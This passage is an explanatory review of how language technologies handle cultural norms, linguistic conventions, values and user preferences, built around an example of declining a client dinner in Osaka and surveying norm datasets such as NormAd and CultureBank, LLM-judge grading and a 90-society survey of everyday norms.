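# Norms, conventions and preferences that language technologies need for cross-cultural interaction

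## What norms, conventions, values and preferences are

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how writing tends to continue, which lets it answer questions, hold a conversation or draft a letter. Assistants that run on such models talk with people in many countries, who have different ideas about how one should behave and speak. To serve these people well, an assistant needs knowledge of their norms, linguistic conventions, values and preferences. Norms are rules or expectations about behaviour that members of a group share. Linguistic conventions are shared ways of using language, such as a form of address or a customary way to refuse. Values are beliefs about what is desirable, and they guide judgement across many situations. Preferences are what a person wants from the assistant.

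A single request can involve norms, conventions, values and preferences. Suppose a user in Osaka asks an assistant to help decline a client's invitation to dinner. Norms determine whether someone in the user's position may decline at all, and conventions determine how to word the refusal and how formal to make it. The user may also be weighing duty to the firm against an evening at home, and their values determine how much each matters. The request leaves open whether the user would prefer a message ready to send or advice on what to do. An assistant that gets the norms, conventions and values right can still fail on this preference, for example by writing a flawless refusal in Japanese for someone who wanted to talk the decision over first.

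### Norms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* uses "norm" broadly, for a group's rules about what its members may, must or must not do in a given situation. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, separates social norms from laws, which a state writes down and enforces, and from moral norms, which people follow regardless of what others do. One sign that a norm is social rather than moral is that "everyone else does it" works as an excuse for breaking it. The excuse works for someone who hasn't paid dues that nobody pays, but not for a soldier who has killed prisoners. It would also work for someone who skipped a client's dinner, so the rule in the Osaka case, if there is one, is a social norm.

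The word "norm" covers both what people do and what they approve of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguished descriptive norms, or what most others do, from injunctive norms, or what most others approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict. Bicchieri's chapter *The Rules We Live By* (2006) describes a society where bribing officials is illegal and many people condemn it, yet bribery is common and tolerated. The two kinds of norm also influence people differently, according to the review *Cultural influences on the effects of social norm appeals*. A descriptive norm is a shortcut for someone who does not know what to do, while an injunctive norm carries the prospect of approval or punishment. The Osaka user might know that half the sales team skips these dinners and that the head of sales thinks everyone should go. An assistant that knew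 only the first fact would give overly casual and possibly bad advice.

Neither fact can move a person who is unaware of it, which is why Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people believe. She sets three conditions:

1. Empirical expectations: people believe that enough of the relevant group follows the rule.
2. Normative expectations: people believe that enough of the group thinks they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they do not.
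3. Conditional preference: people prefer to follow the rule on condition that they hold both of those expectations.

("Preference" in the third condition is the economist's word for how a person ranks the available options. It has nothing to do with what users want from an assistant.)

Suppose the user expects colleagues to accept clients' invitations, and expects both clients and colleagues to think less of anyone who refuses. The user then learns that colleagues regularly decline and that clients do not mind. If the user would now happily stay at home, they were following a social norm. If they would still go because they believe one must honour hospitality, their motive was a moral rule or a personal value.

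None of the three conditions concerns the person's own opinion of the rule. When that opinion conflicts with normative expectations, Bicchieri predicts that the expectations will guide behaviour, and she cites social psychology studies in which people's beliefs about right conduct often do not match what they do. A group can keep following a rule that most of its members dislike because each member mistakes the others' obedience for approval. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. For example, everyone in an office might dread client dinners but attend them because each person thinks the others approve of the custom.

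Researchers commonly measure norms by asking a sample of people about their own views or habits and, as *Cultures and Persons* explains, treating the average as the group's norm. In such an office, asking staff whether they personally approve of compulsory dinners would miss the norm. Researchers can instead ask each person what they take the group's rule to be. *Cultures and Persons* cites evidence that such perceptions, averaged by nation, have at least as much explanatory power as measures of personal values. Watching behaviour can also miss norms, because when everyone obeys a prohibition, there is no behaviour to observe. *The Rules We Live By* mentions the rules against staring at passers-by and against touching people one hardly knows, which newcomers to a country can only learn by trial and error.

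### Conventions

David Lewis gave the standard philosophical account of convention in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains it in detail. Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which people benefit from coordinating their actions and can do so in more than one way. For example, two friends want to dine together and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to. Once they regularly meet at one, neither has any reason to go to the other.

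The wording of a refusal can have the same structure. Suppose the user writes that the evening "is a little difficult". The phrase could serve to refuse, or to ask for another date, and the client could take it either way. In this invented game the first number is the user's payoff and the second the client's:

| | Client takes it as a refusal | Client takes it as a request for another date |
|---|---|---|
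| User means a refusal | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| User means a request for another date | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Either reading works as long as both people use the same one. If an assistant has learned the wrong reading, the user ends up in one of the cells with zeros, however well the assistant writes.

Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in a group's behaviour, in some recurring situation, that meets five conditions: (1) everyone conforms to it; (2) everyone expects everyone else to conform; (3) everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions; (4) everyone prefers general conformity, given that at least all but one conform; and (5) there is an incompatible regularity that everyone would have preferred to follow if at least all but one had followed it. These conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone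 knows it, and so on. The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary, in that the words "a little difficult", for example, are a refusal only by convention.

Philosophers have criticized almost every part of Lewis's definition of convention. Margaret Gilbert objects to its requirement of near-complete conformity, since sending a thank-you note after a dinner party may still be the convention in a circle where few people send one. She and others also object that the definition leaves out the idea that people *should* follow a convention. Lewis had anticipated this objection and argued that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against everyone's wishes, including their own, and others will hold it against them. Gilbert replies that a tendency to become a norm does not make "should" part of what a convention is. Others, including Cailin O'Connor, think that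 conventionality comes in degrees.

Bicchieri's distinction between conventions and social norms is more useful for sorting out the Osaka case than the dispute over Lewis's clauses. In her sense, a convention requires empirical expectations and a conditional preference, but not normative expectations. Her example is greetings. Where everyone else bows, a person who offers a handshake looks uncouth and gets a payoff of 0, while the others lose almost nothing and so have no reason to punish. Social norms arise where interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does best by cheating while the other cooperates, so both cheat, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A norm of cooperation changes the payoffs through sanctions. Cheating a cooperator falls from the best of four outcomes to the third best, and cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation.

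Speech can involve a convention and a norm, in Bicchieri's sense, at the same time. Which Japanese verb form marks respect for a client is as arbitrary as the choice of restaurant, so the form is a convention. Using it towards a client is a norm, since the wrong level of politeness can violate a norm in Japan and Korea, as Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024) point out in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Dataset builders rarely draw the distinction carefully. Liu and colleagues, for example, list a collection of etiquette rules under norms, although Bicchieri counts rules of etiquette as conventions.

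Conventions differ between languages in ways that a literal translation will miss. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of offering help, which a Polish speaker can do politely with an imperative. In English an imperative would sound rude, so a speaker would ask a question instead. German speakers' habitual directness can also offend in English. People may avoid refusing with a plain "no" to prevent a confrontation. Linguists explain many such choices through politeness theory, an account of how speakers protect each other's standing. They use the term pragmatic failure for cases where a listener understands the words but not what the speaker meant by them.

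### Values and preferences

Liu and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, describe values as beliefs about desirable ends or behaviours that people rank by importance and use in judging things. The ranking matters because hardly anyone is against duty or private time, but people differ over which should give way. *The Culture Within* (2026) uses a list of 19 values from Schwartz's work, several of which bear on the dinner. Achievement, face (one's public standing) and interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others) are reasons for going, while self-direction in action and care for those close to one may be reasons for staying at home. Surveys condense such rankings into a few value dimensions on which countries differ.

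Values and norms are only loosely connected. A person can obey a norm without caring about what it protects, and two people who both put duty first may follow different rules about dinners. Researchers still assign values to norms. *The Culture Within* used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to extract norms from country profiles in the Cultural Atlas, a guide to national cultures, turn them into test scenarios, and assign Schwartz values to them. *CCBENCH* (2026) derived norms from health profiles of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Maori, Nepali and Vietnamese), and its instructions called for a set of values drawn from each document instead of a standard list. The value labels in the two tests are therefore hard to compare. They also come from readings of written guides, which are weaker evidence of what people value than their own answers would be.

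Preferences concern how a user wants the assistant to behave. A user can state one ("just write it for me") or show one by picking one response over another. Knowing Japan well is not enough to tell what the Osaka user wants, since two colleagues with the same norms and much the same values might differ, one wanting a finished e-mail and the other wanting to talk through ideas. Rules for conduct between people also do not automatically apply to a machine. *Cultural Compass* (2026) classifies human-human norms separately from human-AI norms, which govern the model's conduct towards its user.

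Researchers use these terms differently. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) sorts tests of culture into four groups: knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias. It uses "culture-as-preference" to mean shared values of the kind that surveys measure, not what users want from an assistant.

### Three ways of dividing up culture

Culture includes much more than these four kinds of knowledge, and the most cited taxonomies for language technology divide it in different ways.

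Hershcovich and colleagues propose four dimensions. Linguistic form and style is how people express things. Common ground is the shared knowledge people use to talk and reason. Aboutness is what they care to talk about. Objectives and values are the goals they pursue, including what they want from technology. Hershcovich and colleagues follow the linguist Steven Bird in arguing that each language community has its own wishes about what technology should do with its language, and that developers who never ask will impose their own. Users may, for example, care less about a fluent translation than about one they can understand. The researchers acknowledge that the dimensions are hard to separate. Formality in Japanese, for example, is a matter of style but also reflects social hierarchy.

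Liu and colleagues sort culture into three branches with eleven elements. The ideational branch covers concepts, knowledge, values, norms and morals, and artifacts such as poems. The linguistic branch covers dialects as one element and styles, registers and genres as another. The social branch, which they found underrepresented in earlier schemes, covers relationships, context, communicative goals and demographics. This branch suits the Osaka request well, because a model needs to know the relationship (supplier and client) and the communicative goal (a refusal) before it can choose a level of politeness.

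In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) examined about 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 to see what researchers had been measuring as culture in large language models (LLMs). None of the papers explicitly defined culture. Each used a dataset to represent it, and the survey calls these representations proxies. A demographic proxy picks out the people, by country, language, religion or age. A semantic proxy picks out the subject matter, which the survey classifies using an existing list of 21 domains, such as food and drink, kinship, or emotions and values. A study of festivals in Indonesia would use both kinds of proxy. Coverage of the domains was uneven. Of 55 papers with a semantic proxy, 25 dealt with emotions and values, but the survey found none on kinship or on pronouns and other function words, which provide many of a language's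 ways of showing respect.

The four kinds of knowledge fall in these schemes roughly as follows.

| | Hershcovich and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Adilazuarda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | Common ground; objectives and values | Ideational: norms and morals | Semantic: emotions and values; social and political relations |
| Linguistic conventions | Linguistic form and style | Linguistic: styles, registers, genres. Social: relationship, communicative goals | Semantic: speech and language; kinship; function words |
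| Values | Objectives and values | Ideational: values | Semantic: emotions and values |
| Preferences | Objectives, as a community's wishes for technology | No element of its own | No domain of its own |

Liu and colleagues' scheme best fits the first three rows because only it gives norms and values separate places. Preferences are harder to place because all three schemes describe what people bring with them from their societies, whereas a wish for a draft instead of advice arises only once there is an assistant to ask. Liu and colleagues do discuss human preferences, but as a means of training models.

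The proxies are most useful for judging what a dataset shows about culture. Of the 90 papers, 37 used region as a proxy and 35 used language. A dataset labelled "Japan" that consists of survey questions about values is evidence about average answers in one country, but it is little evidence of how a supplier in Osaka turns down a client. Language is an equally imperfect proxy. Hershcovich and colleagues note that English speakers do not share a single outlook, and that the fairly homogeneous Nordic culture spans several languages. Anthropologists have long distinguished thin description, an outsider's report that people of some group behave in some way, from thick description, which includes those people's own explanations. "Japanese people refuse indirectly" is a thin description, and a model given only that may word a refusal indirectly even when it is addressed to the user's brother.

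### How researchers question and train language models

A prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives to a model. Most tests of cultural knowledge vary the prompt and compare the responses. In country prompting, the researcher names a country so that the model answers for people there, or adapts to them. Adilazuarda and colleagues reproduce one such test, which uses a question from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. It asks whether people in a named country think it is justifiable to claim government benefits they are not entitled to. The model must choose between "never", "always" and something in between, and the researcher can compare its choice with the survey's results. Other tests let the model write freely, which is closer to real use but harder to score. Researchers can also vary the language of the prompt separately from the country, for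 example by asking about Japan in English or about Poland in Japanese.

Two cautions apply to all such tests. A model that answers like an American when the prompt names no country is showing its default, and it may still answer well for Japan when asked to. Models are also sensitive to wording and layout that have nothing to do with culture, so a difference between two countries' results may come from how the prompt is written.

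Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller and more selective set of texts, such as conversations that follow Japanese business etiquette. This can make the model worse at other things. Preference training is a form of fine-tuning that starts from a preference dataset, which is a set of prompts, each with two or more responses and a record of which one was preferred. For the Osaka request, one response might be a finished e-mail and the other might be three paragraphs of advice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict people's choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, making preferred responses more likely relative to dispreferred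 ones. With either method, the model's responses come to reflect the preferences of whoever did the choosing, so if raters in one country like advice, users in another will get advice.

Free-text responses have to be graded, and human graders are slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) gives its judge a scenario, a reference norm and a model-generated norm, and instructs it to decide whether the two norms have the same meaning, whatever their wording. The judge has to check that the generated norm keeps the same actor, action and conditions and adds no unjustified generalisations. This kind of judge measures agreement with the reference, so if the reference is a stereotype, a model that repeats it will score well.

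### Which evidence bears on which kind of knowledge

To study norms, researchers mainly use written guides and surveys. In a guide such as the Cultural Atlas, the writers describe what they take the norms to be, usually giving one account for a whole country. A survey can measure how much societies differ. For example, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies with estimates by GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers also test models in conversations where a norm applies but nobody has mentioned it, because guides and surveys don't show whether a model will act on it.

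Conventions show up in language use, so researchers count honorifics (words or grammatical forms that mark respect) and forms of address in large collections of text, or set up role-plays in which a person or a model has to refuse, apologise or accept a gift. Asking people how they refuse is a poor substitute, because they use much of this knowledge automatically.

Researchers usually study values through population surveys, which ask thousands of people how much work, family or tradition matters to them. The answers are useful for comparing countries but are a weak guide to what one person will choose on a particular occasion. Evidence about preferences comes from what people say they want, their choices between responses, and records of real conversations with assistants. The assistant can also learn the Osaka user's preference more easily by asking whether they want a draft.

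## Written collections of social norms

A norm collection is a set of short written statements about how people behave or ought to behave, usually labelled with the country, group or situation they apply to. Researchers use these collections to test language models on norms, and sometimes to train the models. A collection can cover dozens of countries without a survey of their residents, but each entry is only as reliable as the person or text it came from.

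### How researchers build a collection

Building a collection usually takes five steps. The examples here come from Rao, Yerukola and colleagues' *NormAd* (2024), a test of etiquette in 75 countries.

1. Choose a source. Rao and colleagues used the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas.
2. Extract statements. GPT-4 Turbo turned the norms for India into short rules, one of which is to pass objects with the right hand or with both hands.
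3. Attach a country and a situation. The researchers filed each rule under its country and under basic etiquette, eating, visiting or gift-giving.
4. Write test items. The same model wrote a story about the rule, in which Alice hands Mark a plate of food with her right hand at a dinner. The test asks whether she behaved acceptably, and the correct answer is "yes".
5. Validate the items. People and models checked that the rule follows from the source, that the story is about the rule, and that the answer is right.

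This validation is weaker than it sounds, because reviewers who compare an item with its source will catch a story that misstates the Cultural Atlas but not a mistake in the Atlas itself. None of the teams described below compared their entries with observed behaviour or with a survey of the people concerned.

### Four kinds of source

Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, can write norms from their own knowledge. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) showed workers 104,000 one-sentence situations from Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and a set of everyday stories. The workers wrote one to five rules of thumb for each situation, in words they might use with a five-year-old. A typical rule is "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The collection preserves conflicts between norms. For example, the rules for punching a friend who had stolen from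 the narrator include one that injuring people is wrong and another that wanting revenge is acceptable. Workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule. These estimates resemble the normative expectations in Bicchieri's definition, although most rules have only one worker's guess. The rules cover only English-speaking North America.

A rule of thumb leaves out most of the circumstances that could overturn it. For *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore had GPT-3 suggest behaviours for 129 settings, such as a bus or a restaurant, and asked workers in the United States to describe circumstances that would make each behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. Drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but unexpected of a barista on duty. Two circumstances that each allow a behaviour can also rule it out when combined. A waiter may drink soda, and people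 may generally drink soda while working, but a waiter may not drink soda while working.

NormBank records the country as one circumstance among many, which is probably closer to how norms operate than labelling every entry with a country. But American workers had to supply the details for other countries. One worker, who probably knew the custom, marked honouring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal, while another marked it as unexpected. When other people reviewed the entries, a majority judged only about half of them fully correct.

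Conversations offer evidence of norms that people follow or break without stating them. In *NormSAGE*, Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022) cut television scripts, negotiations, text messages and phone calls in English and Chinese into short passages, and asked GPT-3 which norms each passage revealed. They then asked GPT-3 whether each norm was correct and whether the passage was relevant to it, and discarded norms with low scores. One norm they kept is that in India it is polite to offer guests food and drink even if they decline. It came from *Outsourced*, a comedy about an American salesman in India, so it may reflect what the scriptwriters expected viewers to find funny. The researchers also hid the names of the cultures in pairs of contrasting norms and asked people familiar with both cultures to match them up, which they did correctly about 80% of the time. This shows that the norms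 are recognisable, but not that they are accurate, since people can also recognise false stereotypes.

Etiquette texts are easier to mine because the rules are already written down. For *EtiCor* (2023), Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi gathered sentences from government-aided websites, tour guides, magazines and tweets, and labelled each as acceptable or unacceptable in one of five world regions. Pointing a chopstick at someone during dinner, for example, is unacceptable in East Asia. In their test, Delphi, a model trained on social norms, judged 68% of the sentences correctly, against 67% for Falcon-40B and 55% for GPT-3.5. All three did best on North America and Europe. The scores are not strictly comparable because they exclude questions that a model failed to answer clearly, of which Delphi had almost 4,000 and GPT-3.5 had 216. *EtiCor++* (2025), a larger version by Dwivedi, Singh and Modi,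 tested GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3.5-mini and found that they also favoured some regions.

Online posts contain customs that no guide has got round to describing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, started from 720,000 English-language TikTok comments on posts with hashtags such as "#cultureshock". One model picked out the comments about culture, and Llama 2 extracted the claims in them. Software then grouped similar claims, dropped groups of fewer than five, and summarised each remaining group as one entry. Part of an entry looks like this:

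| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Cultural group | Norwegian |
| Context | Norway, particularly the north |
| Actor | People, including children and parents |
| Behaviour | Eat candy only on Saturdays and avoid unwrapped candy |
| Agreement | 0.8 |

The agreement figure means that about four in five of the grouped comments treated the behaviour as normal. It doesn't estimate how many Norwegians follow the Saturday custom, and the commenters may not be Norwegian. Because self-reported customs are hard to fact-check, the researchers checked whether related information existed online, not whether the entries were true. Reviewers found such information for 93% of a sample.

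Training on these entries helped a little. One retrained version of Mixtral-8x7B improved from 66.9 to 68.7 on questions about the entries, but lost several points on a separate test of American and Indian judgements. Another version gained slightly on both. In 2026, *NORMCRAFT* still used CultureBank, with GPT-5.6-Luna counting how many claims in a model's response matched the reference entry.

| Collection | Size | Whose view it mainly records |
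|---|---|---|
| *Social Chemistry 101* | 292,000 rules | North American crowd workers |
| *NormBank* | 155,000 norms in situations | Crowd workers in the United States |
| *NormSAGE* | Over 20,000 norms | Scriptwriters and speakers, as GPT-3 interpreted them |
| *EtiCor* | 36,000 sentences | Writers of guides and official websites |
| *NormAd* | 2,633 stories | Writers and interviewees of the Cultural Atlas |
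| *CultureBank* | 12,000 entries from TikTok, 11,000 from Reddit | People commenting on cultural differences |

### NormAd and its three levels of context

Many earlier tests asked direct questions, such as whether it is okay to eat with the left hand in India. Rao and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could apply its knowledge to a particular case. Their stories never name a place. The researchers supply some context separately, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "neutral" when asked whether a character behaved acceptably. In one story, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model can receive three levels of context:

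| Level | What the model receives | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Egypt | Which norm applies, and whether Michael followed it |
| Value and country | Egypt, plus appreciation of the host's effort | The specific norm, and whether Michael followed it |
| Explicit rule | Leaving a little food signifies abundance and shows appreciation | Whether Michael followed the rule |

The correct answer is "no". A model that hasn't learned the Egyptian norm would probably answer "yes", because Michael means to compliment the cook.

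For each country and type of etiquette, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three stories per answer. It based the "yes" and "no" stories on the country's own norms, and the "neutral" stories on norms from elsewhere on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by their responses to the World Values Survey. GPT-4 then helped filter out faulty items. Crowd workers from the United States, Mexico and India reviewed 300 of the stories and confirmed the rules, stories and answers 84% of the time on average. Most of the 75 countries therefore had no reviewers of their own.

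The main results date from 2024 and concern models that have long been replaced:

| Level | Accuracy of the best models | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56% (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct) | Not tested separately |
| Value and country | 59–63% (the same three) | 91.6%, on 36 stories |
| Explicit rule | GPT-4 87.6%, Mistral-7B-Instruct 81.8%, Llama-2-70B-chat 71.3% | 95.6%, on 480 stories |

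Random guessing would score about 33%. The abstract of *NormAd* reports that the best models score below 82% even when given the rule, which is true of Mistral but not of GPT-4. Rao and colleagues may have left GPT-4 out because it had generated the data. The human figure for value and country is a weak basis for comparison with 75 countries, because it comes from graduate students from India, China and South Korea, with each group judging a dozen stories about its own country.

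Models did better on English-speaking countries than on those the map calls African-Islamic. They did worst on gifts, where rules can cover the number and colour of the items. They also recognised acceptable behaviour more readily than violations, which Rao and colleagues took as a sign that models tend to agree with whatever text they are given. Oddly, even when given the rule, the best models got only 42% of the neutral stories right on average, while people got 98%.

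One of the Mexican stories suggests why. It is paired with the rule that it is okay to compliment the food whatever one thinks of it. In the story, a friend turns up unexpectedly at lunch and Alex offers to share. The correct answer is "neutral" because the story has nothing to do with the rule. But the question is whether Alex behaved acceptably, and most people would surely say yes. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), an audit of the test, concludes that the score mixes deciding whether a norm applies with deciding whether the character complied with it.

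The audit helps explain later scores. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), GPT-5 scored 59% on NormAd with no country named and 54% with one, whereas naming the country helped the much smaller Llama-3-8B. The paper's explanation is that heavily trained models settle into Western defaults and respond less to cultural cues. That may be part of the cause, but 54% is also within the range of the best 2024 models, and GPT-5 very likely knows more etiquette than they did. A model that answered "yes" to every neutral story and got all the others right would score 69%, so the neutral stories alone do not explain GPT-5's result. Errors in the items and sensitivity to prompt wording could explain some of the rest. Until someone separates these causes, GPT-5's score is weak evidence of how much etiquette it knows.

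In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), open-weight models debated the stories before settling on an answer. Debate scored higher than a single model that had the explicit rule, and it helped particularly with the neutral stories. This fits the audit, since a second opinion may help a model notice that the rule is irrelevant.

*CURE* (2025) objects instead that right-or-wrong labels do not show whether a model can explain why a behaviour is appropriate. Researchers have kept using NormAd. Agarwal and colleagues, cited in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, included it among several tasks in a 2026 comparison of Indian-focused and general-purpose models. Others have replaced the labels with grades. *CRISP* (2026) draws 222 test items from a pool of 4,192 questions about 19 cultures, and GPT-5.6 Sol grades each response from 1 to 5 using the relevant norm as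 a reference. Human graders agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as well as with one another (0.73 and 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though their agreement with one another was well short of perfect.

### Countries, cultures and disagreement

Critics of norm collections object that a country is not the same as a culture. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the stated limitations of 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024. Of these papers, 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture, and 28% listed as a limitation that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group. Rao and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas captures only the "dominant cultural narrative" of each country.

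Grouping countries into regions makes the problem worse. EtiCor++ groups Russia, Australia and New Zealand with North America and Europe, and Japan with Indonesia. For all of the Middle East and Africa, it gives the label "unacceptable" to the statement that women and men generally eat together. NormAd's African-Islamic group contains 30 countries, including India, Nepal and Laos, so a low average for that group is hard to attribute to any particular culture.

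People within a country also disagree about norms, and most collections give no way to measure how much. Social Chemistry 101 is a partial exception, because 50 people each labelled 400 of its rules. The public version omits these people's age, gender and income, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses details requested from the collection's creators to study who disagreed with whom.

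The best defence of sorting norms by country is that the country is often the only cultural information an assistant has. If a user says only that they are about to visit a family in Cairo, an Egyptian norm is a better starting point than an American one. Builders can also use finer categories, as CultureBank does with its entries for Californians, Italian Americans and international students. Rao and colleagues suggest letting users state their own norms, which would make the explicit-rule level of their test the most realistic one. These arguments justify using a country as a first guess, but not drawing conclusions about how well a model understands "Indian culture". To learn how widely people hold a norm, researchers have to ask them, as they did in the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*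 uses.

### Etiquette guides written for visitors

The Cultural Atlas began as an Australian project to educate the public there about other cultures, and its pages are written for outsiders. Evason, in *South Korean Culture*, explains that Koreans rarely thank someone for holding a door, and adds that "English-speaking westerners" may find this rude. Koreans would hardly think of it as a rule. A guide like this covers what an outsider would notice, so it will tend to leave out norms that Koreans and Australians share, and finer points that matter only among Koreans. CultureBank has the same bias because people are more likely to post about customs that surprised them.

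In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) find this outsider's viewpoint in tests of cultural knowledge generally. Test builders often use the same topics, and sometimes the same questions, for every country, which in one case produced a question about what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving. The answers are also easy to find online, so most models learn them and the test no longer separates models adapted to a culture from those that are not. Branco and colleagues also object to naming the country in the question, because people don't add "in Spain" to everything they ask a chatbot. They wrote guidelines for annotators, used them to build a new test, and report that it better distinguishes between models with and without special training for the culture.

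In the Atlas's defence, it draws on interviews with community members around the world, and religious leaders and academics checked the text. Visitors also use assistants, and an Australian preparing for a first business trip to Seoul needs much of what Evason provides, which a Korean's account of what matters at home might omit. The objection is much stronger when a developer uses the guide to adapt an assistant for people in Seoul. As for the missing country name, an assistant that cannot tell where a user lives has good reason to ask, so a test that names the country still measures something useful, though it leaves out the harder task of recognising when the country matters.

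### When a norm becomes a stereotype

According to one NormSage entry, it is not uncommon in Pakistani culture for a bride and groom to meet for the first time on their wedding day. Even if this is true of some weddings, an assistant that assumed it about a Pakistani user's wedding would be stereotyping her. The entry is what linguists call a generic, a claim about a group that allows exceptions without specifying how many. Branco and colleagues point out that people differ over which generics they accept, so a test built on them can mark a reasonable answer wrong and reward a cliché.

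Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that collections mined from talk about culture can *only* contain stereotypes. They distinguish a habit from people's awareness of it. Many people in the American Midwest say "pop" where others say "soda", so the word is a sign of where a speaker comes from. Once people notice this, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes a piece of cultural knowledge that they can repeat, joke about or get wrong. A program that mines comments about Midwesterners collects this kind of knowledge. The linguist William Labov defined stereotypes as forms that people comment on in this way, so by his definition the program collects stereotypes, and it misses every habit that nobody talks about.

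Such beliefs can outlast the facts behind them. Pittsburgh's reputation for unpretentious, sports-loving people dates from its working-class industrial past, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

This argument is sound, but it depends on Labov's technical sense of "stereotype", in which a stereotype can be perfectly accurate. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an entry is evidence about the people who wrote it, and that whether it is true of the people it describes is a separate question. They do not conclude that the collections are useless. The argument applies less to conversations in which speakers follow a norm without discussing it, although GPT-3 tends to turn such norms into general statements, which brings back some of the problem.

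How an assistant uses an entry matters at least as much as where the entry came from. The assistant can mention the Egyptian dinner norm as something a host may care about, or ask about the user's family customs, without assuming that everyone in Egypt leaves food on the plate. It also needs to know which norms are local. EtiCor++ lists reading the posted visitor rules as etiquette for Europe and North America, though this is sensible advice anywhere. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell universal norms from culture-specific ones.

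### Norms that people negotiate

Zhou and colleagues' most basic objection is that lists present norms as trivia, when people constantly use, enforce and contest them. They cite an exchange between two Latina high-school students from rival gangs. Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia is looking at, and Patricia tells Lupe not to speak Spanish to her because Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough. Patricia takes the question as a claim to be authentically Mexican and rejects it, but her reply confirms that Spanish is the measure of authenticity. The entry "Mexican American students speak Spanish with each other" would leave out the dispute and what each girl was trying to achieve.

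The same behaviour can also mean different things. Some Asian American students put on a "foreign" accent to help their immigrant parents understand them, and use it with classmates as mockery. A list of norms could record both uses, but the students have to judge which one applies each time.

Norms also change, and a list stays the same until somebody updates it. Koch and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Plurification in/of language technology*, consider time perhaps the most critical difficulty, partly because the work of keeping up never ends. They think adding more examples of "other cultures" will not be enough, and want communities to help design the technology and decide what counts as knowledge. CultureBank stores the period its comments come from, which lets a researcher spot old entries but not correct them.

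Zhou and colleagues answer their own objection with a practical approach they call localisation. Developers translated software for many countries long before machines could translate well, because they only needed certain text for certain users. Similarly, a shopping assistant can use an accurate list of dietary rules to avoid buying food that a user's religion forbids, without a general understanding of culture. Narrowing the task can also show that nationality is the wrong category. For example, a health chatbot may need to adjust more to how familiar its users are with medical terms.

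Lists therefore work best when the rule is explicit, the setting is narrow and someone who knows the community can check the entries. The Osaka user's dinner invitation meets few of these conditions. An entry about Japanese business dinners could warn that refusing may cause offence, but how much offence depends on how often the user has declined before and how the client reacted.

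## Surveys of everyday norms compared with model estimates

Between July 2023 and May 2024, researchers asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate it is to cry on a bus, argue in a restaurant or laugh at a funeral. Unlike written collections of norms, this survey, the Global Study of Everyday Norms, records answers from the people whose norms are in question. In 2026 three of the researchers compared these answers with estimates from four language models. The estimates were generally good on which behaviors are appropriate in which settings, but poor on how countries differ.

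### The Global Study of Everyday Norms

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) covers 150 scenarios, made by pairing 15 behaviours with 10 situations. The behaviours include talking, eating, crying, flirting, kissing and using a mobile phone, and the situations include a library, a job interview, a public park and a party. Each participant rated a random selection of scenarios on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate, which the researchers coded from −2.5 to +2.5. They took each society's average rating of a scenario, usually from about 54 people, as its norm.

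According to *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the survey team's own account, nearly 150 researchers took part, and some had to adapt the questions to local sensitivities. They left out questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia, and about both kissing and flirting in Kuwait.

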